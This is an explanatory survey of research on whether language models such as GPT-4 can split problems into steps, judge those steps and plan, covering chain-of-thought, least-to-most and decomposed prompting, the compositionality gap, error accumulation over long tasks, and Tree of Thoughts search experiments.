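# Can pretrained language models such as GPT-4 break problems into steps and judge each step? The evidence

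## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-4, in March 2023. It outperformed earlier models by a wide margin, and researchers soon reported that it could split a hard problem into smaller ones, work through them, and judge along the way whether an intermediate result was correct or worth pursuing. A model with these abilities could solve problems too long to answer in one go and catch some of its own mistakes. People have argued about the claim ever since, and much of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by it.

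### How a model writes

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Nothing gets erased, so a badly chosen token stays in the text, and everything after it has to follow on from it.

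Someone composing a limerick often finds the last rhyme first. Token-by-token writing has no separate stage for that, which is why many people doubted that a language model could look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, sort through the arguments. The defence of the models starts from the chain rule of probability. With r₁, r₂, r₃ standing for the successive tokens of an answer, and the bar meaning "given",

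P(r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) × …

A good enough next-token predictor could reproduce the answers from any process, with the same frequencies, even if they came from a person who planned every line in advance. So writing one token at a time does not rule out planning. But this is true of an ideal predictor, and it does not show that training will ever produce one.

Critics answer that small errors pile up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or just over 0.86. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a single acceptable answer and no repairs. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, a program that spots the error and backs up might still get a good plan out of such a model. (Outside code of this kind, which calls a model repeatedly and decides what to do with its outputs, is a scaffold.)

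Their own worry is about training, where the network predicts each token of an existing answer with all the earlier tokens of that answer in view. Suppose a map has several roads leading out from a centre, and the task is to give the route to a named end point. Only the first move needs foresight, because after it there is just one road to follow. In training, the network sees the correct first move before it predicts the second, so it can fit almost the whole route by looking up the next stop on the map. It therefore gets little help in learning to choose the first move. A model that relied on this lookup would have no plan for a scaffold to recover.

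### GPT-4 and the later reasoning models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the network learned to predict the next token in documents from the internet and from licensed collections. A network that has had only this stage is called a base model. In the second, OpenAI tuned the network by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people say which answers they prefer, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

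The second stage seems to have done little for GPT-4's problem-solving. On the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, the base model and the tuned model did equally well on average. But tuning made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Before tuning, answers to which the model gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. A model could use its confidence to judge its own steps, so if an experiment finds that the tuned model judges poorly, tuning may be part of the reason. OpenAI also listed among GPT-4's limitations that it could be confidently wrong, "not taking care to double-check work when it's likely to make a mistake".

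"Pretrained" is thus a slightly loose description of GPT-4, because the version most people and researchers used had gone through both stages. But GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, and calling it "reasoning-oriented" could confuse it with the reasoning models that came later. A reasoning model is a pretrained model that has been trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long working before it answers. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024. The main difference is the reward, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes as a check against a known correct answer instead of a learned model of human preference. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct final answers in the right format and did not constrain the steps in between.

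According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through this process to break tricky steps into simpler ones and to correct its mistakes. Such models often write reflection, meaning text in which they re-examine what they have already derived. Reflection from a 2026 model is therefore poor evidence about what pretraining alone provides, and GPT-4's failures in 2023 are equally poor evidence about the 2026 model.

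### What Microsoft's researchers saw in 2023

The best-known early observations come from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (March 2023), in which a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck tested a pre-release version of GPT-4. The team reported that GPT-4 did better when told to write out its steps. It also reported failures on tasks that needed looking ahead.

The computer scientist Cal Newport retells one of them in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*. The team gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change a single number on the left to make the total 106. The only whole-number solution is to change the 4 to a 6, which adds two more sevens, or 14. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. In another test, the team asked for a poem whose last line was the first line in reverse. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so the last line had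 to be "Crowd the across voice his heard I."

The poem is stronger evidence than the equation. Bubeck commented that the arithmetic in the equation was shaky, and a single wrong answer cannot distinguish bad arithmetic from a failure to try out changes before committing to one. The problem is also easy for anyone who first writes down "106 − 92 = 14", so the failure may show only what happens when a model answers immediately. The poem's first line has to suit a last line that has not been written yet, and once the model has output the first line, it cannot go back and fix it. Even so, a model that drafted privately before answering could avoid this problem.

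Newport also wrote about the tests in *The New Yorker*, describing planning tasks as the notable exception to a remarkable performance. One of these tasks was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks one at a time between three rods. He concluded in 2024 that language models would never truly plan because their architecture is "static and feedforward", meaning that information passes through the network once, with no loop in which to explore possibilities. That is correct for a single token but not for a whole answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes "14 is two sevens" can use that line a moment later. Newport was writing some months before o1 appeared. His argument still leaves open the narrower question of how far ahead the network can look before it produces the first token.

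### Three capacities and three strengths of claim

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that works through a problem between the question and the final answer. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) reproduces an example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls, buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. The the chain of thought is that 2 cans of 3 balls is 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11.

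Decomposition is splitting a problem into smaller problems whose answers together solve it. Here the smaller problems are finding how many balls the cans hold and adding that number to 5. Step evaluation is judging one intermediate result, either for correctness (is it really 6?) or for promise (does knowing the 6 help reach the answer?). Planning is choosing a sequence of actions because of where it leads, before carrying it out. A solver does a little planning if it counts the balls in the cans first because the total will need that number. A solver that always multiplies before it adds would write the same lines without planning, so easy word problems provide almost no evidence about planning. Researchers test for it with puzzles in which an attractive first move leads to a dead end.

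Claims about each of these capacities vary in strength. The weakest is that the behaviour appears in the model's text. A stronger claim is that it improves the answers. The strongest is that the model uses the step, verdict or plan to reach its answer, and would have answered differently if the step, verdict or plan had been different.

| | It appears in the text | It improves answers | It drives the computation |
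|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The model writes "2 × 3 = 6", then "5 + 6 = 11" | Over many problems, more answers are right with such lines than without | If someone alters the written 6 to a 9, the answer becomes 14 |
| Step evaluation | The model writes "6 is correct" | More answers are right when the model's verdicts decide which steps to keep | The verdict changes when the step is wrong, and the next line obeys the verdict |
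| Planning | The model writes "first the cans, then the total" | The model solves more problems that contain dead ends | A different goal changes the first step, and so does interfering with the network's internal trace of that goal |

The bottom right cell covers latent planning, in which a network may select a later word or step internally without ever writing the plan out. No transcript can show whether this has happened. A network can also write out a plan that nothing in its internal activity depends on.

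Researchers knew early on that the first column does not imply the last. Jason Wei and colleagues, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, cautioned that the resulting text "does not answer whether the neural network is actually reasoning" (quoted by Huang and Chang). In May 2023, *Goat*, a paper about a model specialised in arithmetic, used GPT-4 for comparison on multiplication and division of large numbers. Adding "Solve it step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy only marginally. In some cases the intermediate steps were wrong but the final answer was right, so that answer cannot have followed from the working as written. This does not show that written steps never affect GPT-4's answers, since in other cases a slip such as a miscopied number did end in a wrong answer.

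The middle column can also be misread, because a model that works in steps, or checks and revises, usually produces more text, and sometimes several complete answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that these methods should be compared with a plain method that gets the same number of answers, such as asking the question several times and taking the most common reply. If the plain method does as well, the checking itself has not improved accuracy.

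A model may also produce correct answers from memory. An article in Communications of the ACM distinguishes searching for a plan from retrieving something close to a plan the model has already seen, and warns that better scores alone do not show which of the two a model is doing.

### Who supplied the steps, who judged them, and what leaked

People, not a model, wrote the tennis-ball working as a demonstration to put before a new question, so that the model would answer in the same style. This is common in the experiments, and there is nothing wrong with it. But if the prompt shows how to divide up this type of problem, a model that succeeds has carried out a decomposition that somebody else devised. In the search experiments in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the researchers decided what would count as one step, such as a single equation in a number puzzle, and GPT-4 proposed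 and judged the steps.

*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) objects to the idea that a weak reasoner can be rescued by handing parts of a problem to specialised helpers. Dividing the problem, choosing a helper for each part and combining the results all require reasoning, so the paper calls the proposal a "Catch-22". The objection is strongest when dividing the problem is the hard part, as in a difficult proof, and much weaker when a routine division will do and the difficulty is in carrying out each part without mistakes.

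The judge may be a person, the model itself, another model, or a program. An external verifier is a program, separate from the model, that checks an answer by fixed rules. Such a program is well suited to checking answers in the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24 (for example, 1 × 1 × 4 × 6). *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces messages that a verifier returned to a model playing this game. One message states only that the answer is not correct. Another, sent after an answer that lacked a parenthesis, adds that the expression is malformed but not where or how. A more detailed message states that the expression contains 6, 1 and 4 when it must contain exactly 1, 1, 4 and 6. Feedback that detailed does part of the model's work because it locates the mistake.

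Less mechanical judges can accept a wrong step or answer (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). Human judges can make these errors too. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), volunteers ranging from undergraduates to professors tried to prove undergraduate-level statements with help from GPT-4 and two older models, and rated each reply for correctness. According to the paper, participants who did not already know how to solve a problem may have misjudged the replies, and fluent prose makes errors easy to miss.

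The right answer can also leak in less obvious ways, such as through the training data. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems much like Roger's. These were not the test questions, but they were very similar, so GPT-4's score of 92% is weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems than it appears to be.

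The rule for stopping can also raise a model's score without showing that it can judge its own work. Some early studies had a model answer, criticise its answer and try again, and used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues point out that this protects right answers from revision while giving wrong ones another chance, so the score can rise but never fall. On a question with five options, a model that guessed at random among the other four after each rejection would, on average, correct a quarter of its errors on the first retry, without understanding what was wrong with any of them. In real use, there is no answer key to decide when the model should stop.

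They therefore proposed testing intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside information on whether it was right, and so may change a correct answer to a wrong one. Much of the literature uses "self-correction" more broadly, to include revision based on criticism from a web search, a code interpreter or a second model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates the two because improvement with outside feedback does not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. If someone tells a model that 13 is wrong for Roger's tennis balls and it then answers 11, it has used the feedback well, but this does not show whether it would have doubted the 13 unprompted.

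Even without an answer key, a test can overstate the benefit of correction if the model lacked useful information on its first attempt. Huang and colleagues found that some feedback prompts contained instructions that belonged in the original prompt, so the "correction" stage was the first time the model received the full task. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out a general condition in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* To show that a model can improve on its best work, a test must start with the best answer the model can give, using any information from the correction stage that could practically be supplied earlier. A system that may search the web only while revising fails this condition, because it could have searched before answering. It may still be useful, but whether its final answers beat those of other methods is a separate question, which requires comparing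 them with strong alternatives and not just with its own first draft.

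## Prompting experiments on breaking a problem into parts

Researchers had language models working in steps before GPT-4 existed. Most of the early experiments used versions of its predecessor, GPT-3, and changed only the prompt. The models got no further training, so any improvement had to come either from an ability they already had or from something the researchers wrote into the prompt, and it is often hard to tell which.

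### Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt usually contains a few solved problems followed by a new one, and the model writes its working and its answer in a single reply. Kojima and colleagues (2022) left out the solved problems and simply told the model to think step by step, so it had to choose the steps itself.

Chain-of-thought prompting does worse when the new problem is longer than the solved examples in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to overcome this by calling the model several times. In their example problem, Amy takes 4 minutes to climb to the top of a water slide and 1 minute to slide down. The question is how many times she can slide before the slide closes in 15 minutes.

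The first call only splits the problem into subproblems. Its prompt contains examples of such splits, followed by Amy's problem, and the model outputs the subproblem "How long does each trip take?" The second call's prompt contains examples of solved problems, followed by that question, and the model calculates that a trip takes 4 + 1 = 5 minutes. The scaffold then adds this question and its answer to the prompt, followed by the original question, so the model only has to divide 15 by 5 to get 3. A problem with more parts takes more calls, and each call's prompt includes all the earlier answers.

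Zhou and colleagues tested the method on code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". In the SCAN benchmark, it had to turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions (jump, look, look, look). They also used the word problems in GSM8K and the numerical questions in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

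| Task | Chain of thought, % correct | Least-to-most, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long action sequences | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| DROP, questions not about football | 74.8 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| GSM8K, problems with 2 steps | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K, problems with 5 or more steps | 39.1 | 45.2 |

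A longer prompt does not explain the gain on long lists. When Zhou and colleagues put eight worked examples in the chain-of-thought prompt instead of two, the score on twelve-word lists rose only to 38.4%.

But in the tasks with the largest gains, people had worked out how to split the problem. The last-letters prompt showed how to split a list into its first word, then its first two words, then its first three. The model only had to continue the pattern, and it did so perfectly on lists of up to twelve words. For SCAN, the researchers wrote eight examples of how to split a command and fourteen of how to translate one, choosing the translation examples to cover everything the commands can mean. GPT-3 scored 99.7%, an impressive result that shows it could apply the researchers' method to much longer commands than it had seen.

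GSM8K better tests whether the model can work out how to split a problem. The prompt contained one two-step example, about two girls counting apples, so the model had to find most of the structure of a five-step problem itself. The overall gain on GSM8K shrank to 1.5 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also found that when a person wrote the decomposition, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed. So on these problems the model could mostly do the parts but had trouble choosing them. The researchers add that a prompt for splitting word problems does not teach a model to split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which needs new examples.

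### Giving each part its own prompt

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) went further by giving each kind of subproblem its own prompt. Suppose the task is to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan". One prompt, the decomposer, gets the model to write the first sub-question, asking for the words in the name. A controller program passes this to a second prompt that contains only examples of splitting text into words. The answer goes back to the decomposer, which produces the next sub-question, and the process repeats until the answer is "J R". A sub-question can also go to an ordinary program, such as a search engine, or to another decomposer if it is still too hard.

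Picking out a letter from the middle of a word was too hard for the GPT-3 version the researchers used, so they split that job into numbering the letters and then looking up the right number. To test whether the method helped only because it spelled out this procedure, they also wrote the whole procedure into a single chain-of-thought prompt. The separate prompts still did better, and their accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew to five words. In another test, an older GPT-3 model reversed lists of words by halving them until each piece had three words, reversing the pieces and joining them up. This worked on longer lists than chain-of-thought prompting could manage. Writing the same recursion out as one chain failed because the prompt became too long and tangled.

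These comparisons are good evidence that isolating a subproblem makes it easier for the model, but weak evidence that the model can find the subproblems itself, because people wrote example decompositions for every task.

One of the largest gains in the paper also came from reading the model's answers correctly and had little to do with solving problems in parts. On arithmetic word problems, researchers commonly used a script to find the number after the words "answer is", which missed correct answers phrased differently. Khot and colleagues instead used a second call to GPT-3 to extract the answer from the working. Accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on the MultiArith benchmark and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is far larger than the one from least-to-most prompting.

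### When a model knows the parts but misses the whole

Splitting a problem into parts can help even when the model knows every fact it needs. To name the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model must connect two facts: Hamlet is from Denmark, and Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. It may answer a separate question about each fact correctly and still get the combined question wrong. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found this problem in GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and called it the compositionality gap. They measured the gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose parts it gets right.

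The gap is easy to see in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three models with between one and two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 20 such chains of facts. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 first questions and all of the second ones. They got 12, 12 and 11 of the combined questions right. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark".

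Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in larger models. Their tasks included going from a book to its author's year of birth, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling it. The ordinary models had to answer without writing out any working. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. Pushkin and Abbe recount in *LEAD* (2026) that Press and colleagues had found no such improvement with size. The newer figures suggest that size helps, but with diminishing returns, since the 405-billion-parameter model did no better than one with 70 billion.

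Reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of working, had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini missed 18% of the combined questions whose parts it knew, while GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model of the same generation, missed 49%. DeepSeek's models missed 31% with reasoning and 41% without. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about the cause because OpenAI discloses little about how o4-mini works. Still, one would expect an improvement, because once the model has written "Denmark", the rest of the question is a simple lookup.

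The gap depends a good deal on the questions. In the multilingual tests in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), failures of this kind reached at most 18%. Khandelwal and Pavlick's test was probably harder than a question in plain English, because their prompts gave ten input-output pairs with no description of the task, so the models also had to infer the rule.

Models have since become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-fact questions right, while always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro,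 from late 2025, got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% with three facts to chain, but no model did much better than chance with four. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but he thinks there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

A model might also have seen the combined fact in its training data, so that it had nothing to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an attempt to rule this out by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Greenblatt objects that models seem to handle facts from this kind of late training differently from facts they learned in pretraining, so he used real facts in combinations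 that were unlikely to appear together anywhere. His results are the better guide to what a model can do with ordinary knowledge, and GPT-4 scored close to the bottom. Writing out the intermediate fact was therefore close to necessary for GPT-4, whereas a 2025 model could sometimes combine the facts without it.

### Long sequences of easy steps

The tasks so far need only a few steps. On longer tasks, execution also becomes a problem, because a model can choose all the right steps and still make a mistake carrying them out. As with wrong tokens, if each step independently succeeds with probability p and the model corrects no mistakes, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ.

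| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Success falls below 50% at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 0% | about 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 0% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

The last column comes from setting pⁿ equal to one half, which gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), rounded up. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test with one-step questions, but it makes the model equally reliable over sequences about ten times as long.

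Least-to-most prompting fits this pattern. It scored 94% on four-word lists and 74% on twelve-word lists, roughly what we would expect if the model added each new letter correctly 97% or 98% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the errors were mistakes in joining letters, such as adding "w" to "dte" and getting "dte". The model split the lists into shorter ones correctly.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that tests only whether a model can carry out steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to choose the steps. Most of the models they tried were almost perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns even the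 best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen proportion of the totals were wrong. The more errors they put in, the more new errors the model made, even though the question on each turn was as easy as before. They attribute this to training, because a network trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they were just as susceptible as smaller models when it did.

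Early errors are a problem for any method that passes earlier answers forward, as least-to-most prompting does. An early error makes the final answer wrong and may also make later errors more likely. Telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve this, but removing the earlier turns from view helped, as did using a reasoning model. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong, and their working did not refer back to those totals.

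Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six words. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These counts slightly overstate how much sequential work the models can do, since a model can add up a list in any order, or in groups.

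Pushkin and Abbe studied sequences in which the order does matter. Their main task is a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces stand in a row with one empty cell between them and have to swap sides. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. The prompt explains how to pick a good move in any position, so here too the model only has to follow a given procedure. When it wrote the whole solution in one reply, it failed on fairly small puzzles. It got much further when a scaffold made a new call for each move and showed it only the current board.

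Splitting the work this finely has its own weakness, because no later call can tell that an earlier one went wrong. Nor were the errors spread evenly. Most moves were almost always right, but on puzzles with n of 12 or more, a few had an error rate above 50% for o4-mini. The model usually picked the right move and then miscopied the board, for instance by leaving out one piece from a long row of the same colour. (On Tower of Hanoi, which they also tried, no move had an error rate above 8%, and one call per move worked well.)

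The usual remedy for unreliable steps is to ask several times and take the most common answer. That works for random errors, but if the model is wrong more often than right on a particular move, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Pushkin and Abbe instead have the model predict eight moves ahead when the votes disagree, then count the predictions that overlapping runs make for the same move. A mistake can then show up as a contradiction a few moves later. At n = 13, o4-mini never solved the puzzle with one call per move, with or without voting, but solved it 80% of the time with the look-ahead. GPT-5.2 had the same trouble at n = 15, where the look-ahead raised its score from 0% to 87%, but at n = 16 it scored 96% with voting alone. Long sequences therefore fail partly because of particular steps, and the formula pⁿ can be badly wrong for any one puzzle.

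### Splitting a new kind of problem with fewer hints

Decomposition is of limited use as a general method if people have to write new examples for every kind of problem. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the need for such examples in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. Their scaffold prompts the model either to split a problem or to declare it simple enough to solve directly. It repeats this for each part until only simple problems remain, and then has the model merge the answers. A part can also depend on another part's answer. For example, if the task is to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list, the model can make the reversal wait for the lengths.

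The experiments used Llama 3 70B, an ordinary model from 2024. To give all methods similar amounts of computing, the researchers had chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting produce many solutions to each problem and pick the most consistent one. In practice, these older methods often used more computing. On lists of 90 words, chain-of-thought prompting used nearly twice as much by the paper's formula.

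When the examples came from the same task (again, joining letters from a list of words), the recursive method overtook least-to-most prompting between 20 and 50 words. When they came only from other tasks, it overtook chain-of-thought prompting between 10 and 20 words, or between 5 and 7 on the task of reversing word lengths. For shorter lists, splitting either didn't improve results or made them worse. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues derive a condition that accounts for this. Splitting can help only if splitting and merging together are more reliable than solving the problem directly. For example, a model that splits perfectly but merges correctly only 96% of the time cannot gain by splitting a problem it already solves 97% of the time.

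The "generic" prompts still contained a fair amount of help. They included the option of dividing the data into roughly equal portions and applying the same instruction to each, and one of the examples used this method to find the longest word in a list. So the model had to recognise that the method suited a new task, but it didn't have to invent the method.

With generic examples, the model split the problem correctly every time, at every length from 5 to 90 words. At 90 words, it also solved 90% of the simple pieces correctly, and 81% of its merges were right. But only 11% of its final answers were correct, because a single error anywhere usually spoils the result. The merging prompt invited the model to fix mistakes, and in one case the model noticed that a sub-question was missing its list of words and solved the whole problem directly instead. A wrong letter in an otherwise normal answer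 is much harder to spot than a missing list.

Taken alone, decomposition helps a model that can do the parts and has an easy way to find them. The parts are easy to find almost by design in tasks like joining letters and adding up numbers, so success on them is weak evidence of planning. GSM8K is closer to a real test of choosing the parts, and GPT-3 gained little on it until people chose the parts for it. Reasoning models now split problems without any examples, which their further training encourages, so GPT-3's weakness here does not carry over to them. Errors in execution are a more general problem. In nearly all of these methods, a wrong intermediate answer is passed to the next step just like a right one, and making the parts smaller only adds more places where that can happen.

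## Search experiments in which GPT-4 proposed and scored each step

A search method produces several candidates for each step, judges them and continues only from the best, so it can drop a wrong step instead of building on it. In May 2023, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 both propose and judge the steps, a method they called Tree of Thoughts. It solved 74% of the games in one number puzzle, while chain-of-thought prompting solved 4%.

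### How the search works

In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began to describe problem solving as a search through a tree. The problem is the root, every possible step is a branch, and a solution is a path that ends in a correct answer. Most trees are too large to explore in full, so a search needs a way to tell which branches are promising. Programmers wrote rules for judging branches for the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo learned to judge them in training, and Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge them.

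A state, written s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], consists of the problem x and the steps taken so far, or "thoughts", z₁ to zᵢ. The thought generator prompts GPT-4 to write k candidates for the next step. If the steps are long, such as a paragraph each, the scaffold calls GPT-4 k times and relies on random sampling to make the replies differ. If they are short, it requests a list in one call, because separate calls would often return the same step. The state evaluator then prompts GPT-4 to judge the resulting states, either by rating each one alone or by comparing several and voting for the best.

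Ordinary code runs the search. In breadth-first search, the code collects the candidates at one depth, keeps the b best and permanently discards the rest. In depth-first search, it follows the most promising candidate as far as it can. If the evaluator's rating of a state is too low, the code prunes that state, ignoring everything beyond it, and returns to the previous state to try the next candidate.

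### The Game of 24

Yao and colleagues tested breadth-first search on 100 games of 24, all fairly hard judging by how long people take to solve them. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step combines two numbers into one, so three steps finish the game:

- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

In the first round, GPT-4 lists possible first steps. Using an evaluator prompt, it then tries a few combinations of the numbers left after each step and judges whether they can still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". If 4 and 6 are left, the answer should be "sure", because 4 × 6 = 24. If 1, 2 and 3 are left, it should be "impossible", because the numbers are too small. If the attempts are inconclusive, the answer is "maybe", so 4, 4 and 10 can stay in the search even if GPT-4 overlooks (10 − 4) × 4.

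GPT-4 labels each candidate three times, and the code turns the labels into a score and keeps the five best candidates. In the second round, GPT-4 proposes steps from each of those five, and the code again keeps only five. The third round completes the equations.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
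| Up to 10 rounds of refinement, with GPT-4 told when it was wrong | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates | 74% |

"Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right. In many tasks that would be unrealistic, since nobody could tell which attempt to use, but here a short program can check them all. The fairest comparison is therefore the search's 74% against the 49% for best of 100. The gain did not come just from generating more text, since the search generated about 5,500 tokens per game and the 100 chains about 6,700, although the search cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

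About 60% of the chains had failed after their first step. For example, a chain that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 has 10, 13 and 13 left, and no combination of those makes 24. The chain cannot undo that step, but the search can continue from other candidates.

Keeping five candidates also makes up for bad judging. With only one, the game is lost as soon as a dead end gets the top score. With five, a good step only has to rank among the top five. (In later tests on the same game, GPT-4 often rejected its own correct answers, but a search can tolerate many such errors as long as good candidates usually outrank bad ones.)

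To compare the two jobs, Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one or both of them.

| Proposes steps | Judges them | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Replacing GPT-4 with a weaker model lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points when the weaker model judged steps and by 43 when it proposed them, so good proposals mattered more than good judging. The paper doesn't include a search with random scores for this game, which would have shown how much judging adds.

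GPT-4 chose which numbers to combine, did the arithmetic and labelled the results, but the researchers had already decided to split each solution into three equations, and their code ran the search. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 can judge steps than that it can break problems into them. The steps were also unusually easy to judge. When two numbers are left, there are only six operations to try (adding, multiplying, and subtracting or dividing in either order). A whole game has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of steps, so a simple program could try them all.

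### Writing and crosswords

In one of the other two tasks, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. During the search, it wrote five plans and voted for the best, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 also graded the results out of 10. Passages from the search averaged 7.56, those written from a single plan 6.93, and those written with no plan 6.19. A model's grades for its own writing are weak evidence, but some of the researchers also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the passage from the search in 41 pairs and the one from a single plan in 21, and found the other 38 pairs about equally coherent.

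But GPT-4 did just as well with a much simpler method. It wrote a passage with no plan and then revised it up to five times, and the average grade was 7.67. So there is little reason to think the tree itself was what helped on this task.

The crossword experiment used depth-first search on five-by-five grids with ten clues each. After each new word, the code worked out which letters the remaining answers had to contain and asked GPT-4 whether each clue could still be filled. If GPT-4 answered "impossible" for any clue, the code pruned that state. The search ran for at most 100 steps and then output the deepest state it had reached. There were 20 puzzles, so 5% in the last column is one puzzle.

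| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Tree search, with the best state chosen using the answer key | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

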